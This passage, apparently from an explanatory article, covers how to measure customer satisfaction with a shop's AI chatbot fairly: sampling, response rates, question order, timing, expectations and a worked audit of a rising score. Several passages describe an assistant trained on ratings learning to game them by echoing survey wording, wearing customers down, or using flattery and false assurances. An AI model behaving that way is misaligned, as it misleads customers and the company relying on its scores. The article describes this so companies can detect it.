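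Kapa's dashboard shows the score once there are ten ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, an average of ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.32 points, so two such averages could easily differ by half a point by chance. To estimate the difference between two versions to within 0.1 points, a company would need about 770 ratings of each.

### Counting the people who don't answer

Customers in a random sample can still ignore the request, but the company can publish how many responded. Suppose a share *ρ* of the sample answers on a scale of 1 to 5, with an average of *m*. The sample's true average then lies between *ρm* + (1 − *ρ*), if all the others would have given a 1, and *ρm* + 5(1 − *ρ*), if they would all have given a 5.

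If the average rating is 4.0 and 60% of customers respond, the average for all customers lies between 2.8 and 4.4. With a response rate of 6%, about the level in the chatbot data that Hong and Potteiger studied, it lies between 1.2 and 4.9. These limits assume that the customers who didn't respond would all give the lowest rating or all give the highest. That is very unlikely, but readers who know the response rate can see how far the score depends on assumptions about these customers. The company can narrow the range by choosing a few hundred of them at random and trying harder to reach them, for instance by telephone.

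A response rate can mislead if a company reports it only for the people it invited. A company that surveys its 500 happiest customers and gets 450 answers can truthfully advertise a response rate of 90%. Readers need to know how many customers were eligible, how many the company asked and how it chose them.

Random sampling also doesn't hold the customer base constant. Rego, Morgan and Fornell found in 2013 that companies with a larger market share tended to have less satisfied customers later. They attribute this to companies with more customers having to serve a wider range of tastes with the same product. A growing shop's score could therefore fall even if its sampling is perfect and its chatbot has not become worse for anyone.

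### Fixing the question and the moment

The order of questions on a form can affect ratings even if the wording stays the same. Zhou and Liu (2026) compared forms that ask for a star rating before a written review with forms that ask for the review first. In three experiments and a large set of existing data, asking for the rating first raised ratings of good service and lowered ratings of bad service. They suggest that the order changes how much people rely on their feelings and how much thought they put in. The effect was stronger for products people buy for pleasure.

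A shop that mostly serves customers well could therefore raise its average rating by moving the stars above the text box. The same change would lower a poor competitor's average, so the gap between them would grow even though neither had changed its service.

The day of the week also affects ratings. According to the American Marketing Association's *Customers leave more negative reviews on weekends*, weekend reviews contain fewer five-star ratings and more ratings of one to three stars, even after accounting for the quality of what people reviewed. Field experiments found that requests sent on weekends also bring in more negative reviews. The association advises companies to send requests on weekdays. A company that switches to weekdays will get a higher score without having done anything for its customers, so comparing that score with the previous month's will be misleading.

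A company that wants comparable figures should keep the wording, scale, order, channel and timing of its survey the same, and timing includes the mix of days. If it has to change something, it can give a random half of the sample the old version for a while, as Gallup did with its political questions. The gap between the halves shows how much of any rise comes from the new version.

Even when the survey form is fixed, an assistant can prepare customers for it during the chat. If the survey asks whether the assistant was "helpful", an assistant trained on the results may learn to end every conversation with "I hope that was helpful", like the hospital staff who repeated the word "always". The company can check for this by searching transcripts for the survey's wording and by asking a small random group a differently worded question that never enters the training data.

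### Separating expectations from performance

A shop can't easily hide its chatbot's name and description from customers, as some leaderboards do with models' names. It can instead measure what customers expect, as Morabito and colleagues propose for AI systems. Stating an expectation can lower the later rating, so the shop should ask a separate random group of customers what they expect. It would then know how average expectations changed from March to April, but it couldn't link them to individual ratings.

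Any question about what users expect has to come before the chat. In a field study at a restaurant, Oliver and Burke used realistic reviews to raise or lower diners' expectations. The meal later changed what diners remembered expecting. The effect of the reviews also faded as the meal went on.

Events outside a company's control can also change expectations. Rossi and Schleef (2026) studied film ratings after the announcement of Academy Award nominations, which changes neither the film nor the ticket price. On the site MovieLens, nominated films lost between 0.018 and 0.037 stars relative to other films. People seem to have expected more of them and felt disappointed. Unlike most of the consumer studies, this is one of the cases in which high expectations lower ratings.

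Nominations also change who watches a film, so Rossi and Schleef matched people who rated it after the announcement with earlier raters who had similar tastes and rating habits.

| Comparison of the same film before and after | Change in stars |
|---|---|
| MovieLens, all raters | −0.039 |
| MovieLens, matched raters | −0.047 |
| IMDb, all raters | −0.149 |
| IMDb, matched raters | −0.162 |

The drop was slightly larger after matching, apparently because nominations attract more lenient viewers, whose higher ratings offset part of the disappointment. Similarly, an average may stay flat because a change in expectations and a change in audience cancel each other out. The matching can't account for every difference between viewers, and the data record when people rated a film but not when they saw it.

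A company that controls its own descriptions can do better than matching by showing the old description to a random group of customers and the new one to everyone else. Any difference in ratings must then come from the description. The company has to count everyone who saw each description, including those who left without starting a chat, or a discouraging description will again look better than it is.

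### Checking what happened afterwards

A delayed follow-up survey can catch ratings based on a false belief, such as the belief that the assistant had booked a flight, if customers know the outcome by then. The company should contact people outside the product so that it also reaches those who have stopped using the assistant. Even a delayed survey can't reveal faults that customers haven't noticed, such as small overcharges, so the company has to find those in its own records.

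A well-timed question can influence what customers say more easily than what they do. The shop could count how many customers contact it again about the same problem within a week, and how many return what they bought on the chatbot's advice. A fall in repeat contacts along with a rise in ratings would be better evidence of satisfaction than either alone. If ratings and repeat contacts both rise, the ratings are probably unreliable.

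Behaviour is an imperfect check, though. In 2023, Mittal and others combined 535 correlations from 245 articles and found that satisfied customers tended to stay longer and spend more, but that the strength of these links varied greatly with the setting and the measure. Weak sales after a rise in satisfaction therefore don't prove that anyone manipulated the score.

Customers who can't leave are an extreme case. Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego studied American utility companies, whose customers have no other supplier, and found that satisfaction had no detectable effect on later revenue. Companies with more satisfied customers did have higher profits, because they spent less on things like customer service. A utility can't judge its service by how many customers it keeps, but it might learn a good deal from the number of complaint calls. The same could apply to office workers who have to use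 the AI assistant their employer bought.

A rating request can change what people do, so behaviour is comparable only between groups that received the same requests. An assistant can also learn to influence behavioural measures if the company trains it on them. For example, repeat contacts fall when customers get good answers, but also when the assistant is so tiresome that they give up. A company needs at least one measure that it doesn't use to train the assistant or to choose between versions.

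### An audit of a higher score

Suppose the shop's score was 3.80 in March and 4.20 in April. In March, it emailed the survey to a random sample of customers. For April, it described the chatbot more modestly and replaced the email with a prompt that appeared after a customer typed "thanks". It showed this prompt mainly to customers who, its software predicted, would be satisfied.

An analyst at the shop wants to know how much of the rise reflects better service. Before April, she sets aside a random sample of customers who will get the March email instead of the new prompt. A random half of the sample see the new description, and the rest see the old one. The assistant cannot tell who is in the sample.

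| Month | Description | How and whom the shop asks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | New | New prompt, selected customers | 4.20 |
| April | New | March email, random customers | 3.90 |
| April | Old | March email, random customers | 3.82 |
| March | Old | March email, random customers | 3.80 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect, so she can divide up the rise by subtracting:

- 4.20 − 3.90 = 0.30 comes from how and whom the shop asked.
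- 3.90 − 3.82 = 0.08 comes from the expectations set by the new description.
- 3.82 − 3.80 = 0.02 comes from the service.

Three-quarters of the rise came from the change in the survey, and only a twentieth from anything the chatbot did better.

The small differences are uncertain. If each average is based on 1,000 answers with a standard deviation of 1, every difference has a margin of error of about 0.09. The difference of 0.30 is clearly too large to be due to chance. The effect of expectations could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.17, and the service could have got worse by up to 0.07 or better by up to 0.11. The analyst would need about 19,000 answers in each group to measure the service effect to within 0.02.

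The division also assumes that the effects add up. The analyst has no group that saw the old description and got the new prompt. If the effects add up, that group would average 4.12. But suppose it would average 4.00, because customers with modest expectations are especially pleased just after a success. The new description would then raise the average rating by 0.20 under the new prompt and only 0.08 under the old email, so no single number would describe its effect. Adding the missing group to the audit would show whether the effects add up.

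The analyst could use another group to find out whether the new prompt works mainly through its timing or through selection. If randomly chosen customers see the prompt and give an average rating of 4.05, then 0.15 of the 0.30 difference comes from choosing whom to ask and 0.15 from asking them differently. Only the selection must always be corrected. The shop might have good reasons to keep the new prompt, and can do so if it stops comparing the new results with those from March.

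Whether the 0.08 is a benefit to customers depends on which of the two descriptions was accurate.

The estimate for the service is the only one that compares different months, so it includes anything else that changed between March and April. If the shop ran a big advertising campaign in between, a better chatbot might have served customers who were harder to please. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the March chatbot running for a random group of customers in April, with the same description and the same survey. Any difference in ratings would then come from the chatbots themselves. Flattery or false assurances could still raise ratings, as better answers would, so she would also compare how many problems each chatbot solved.
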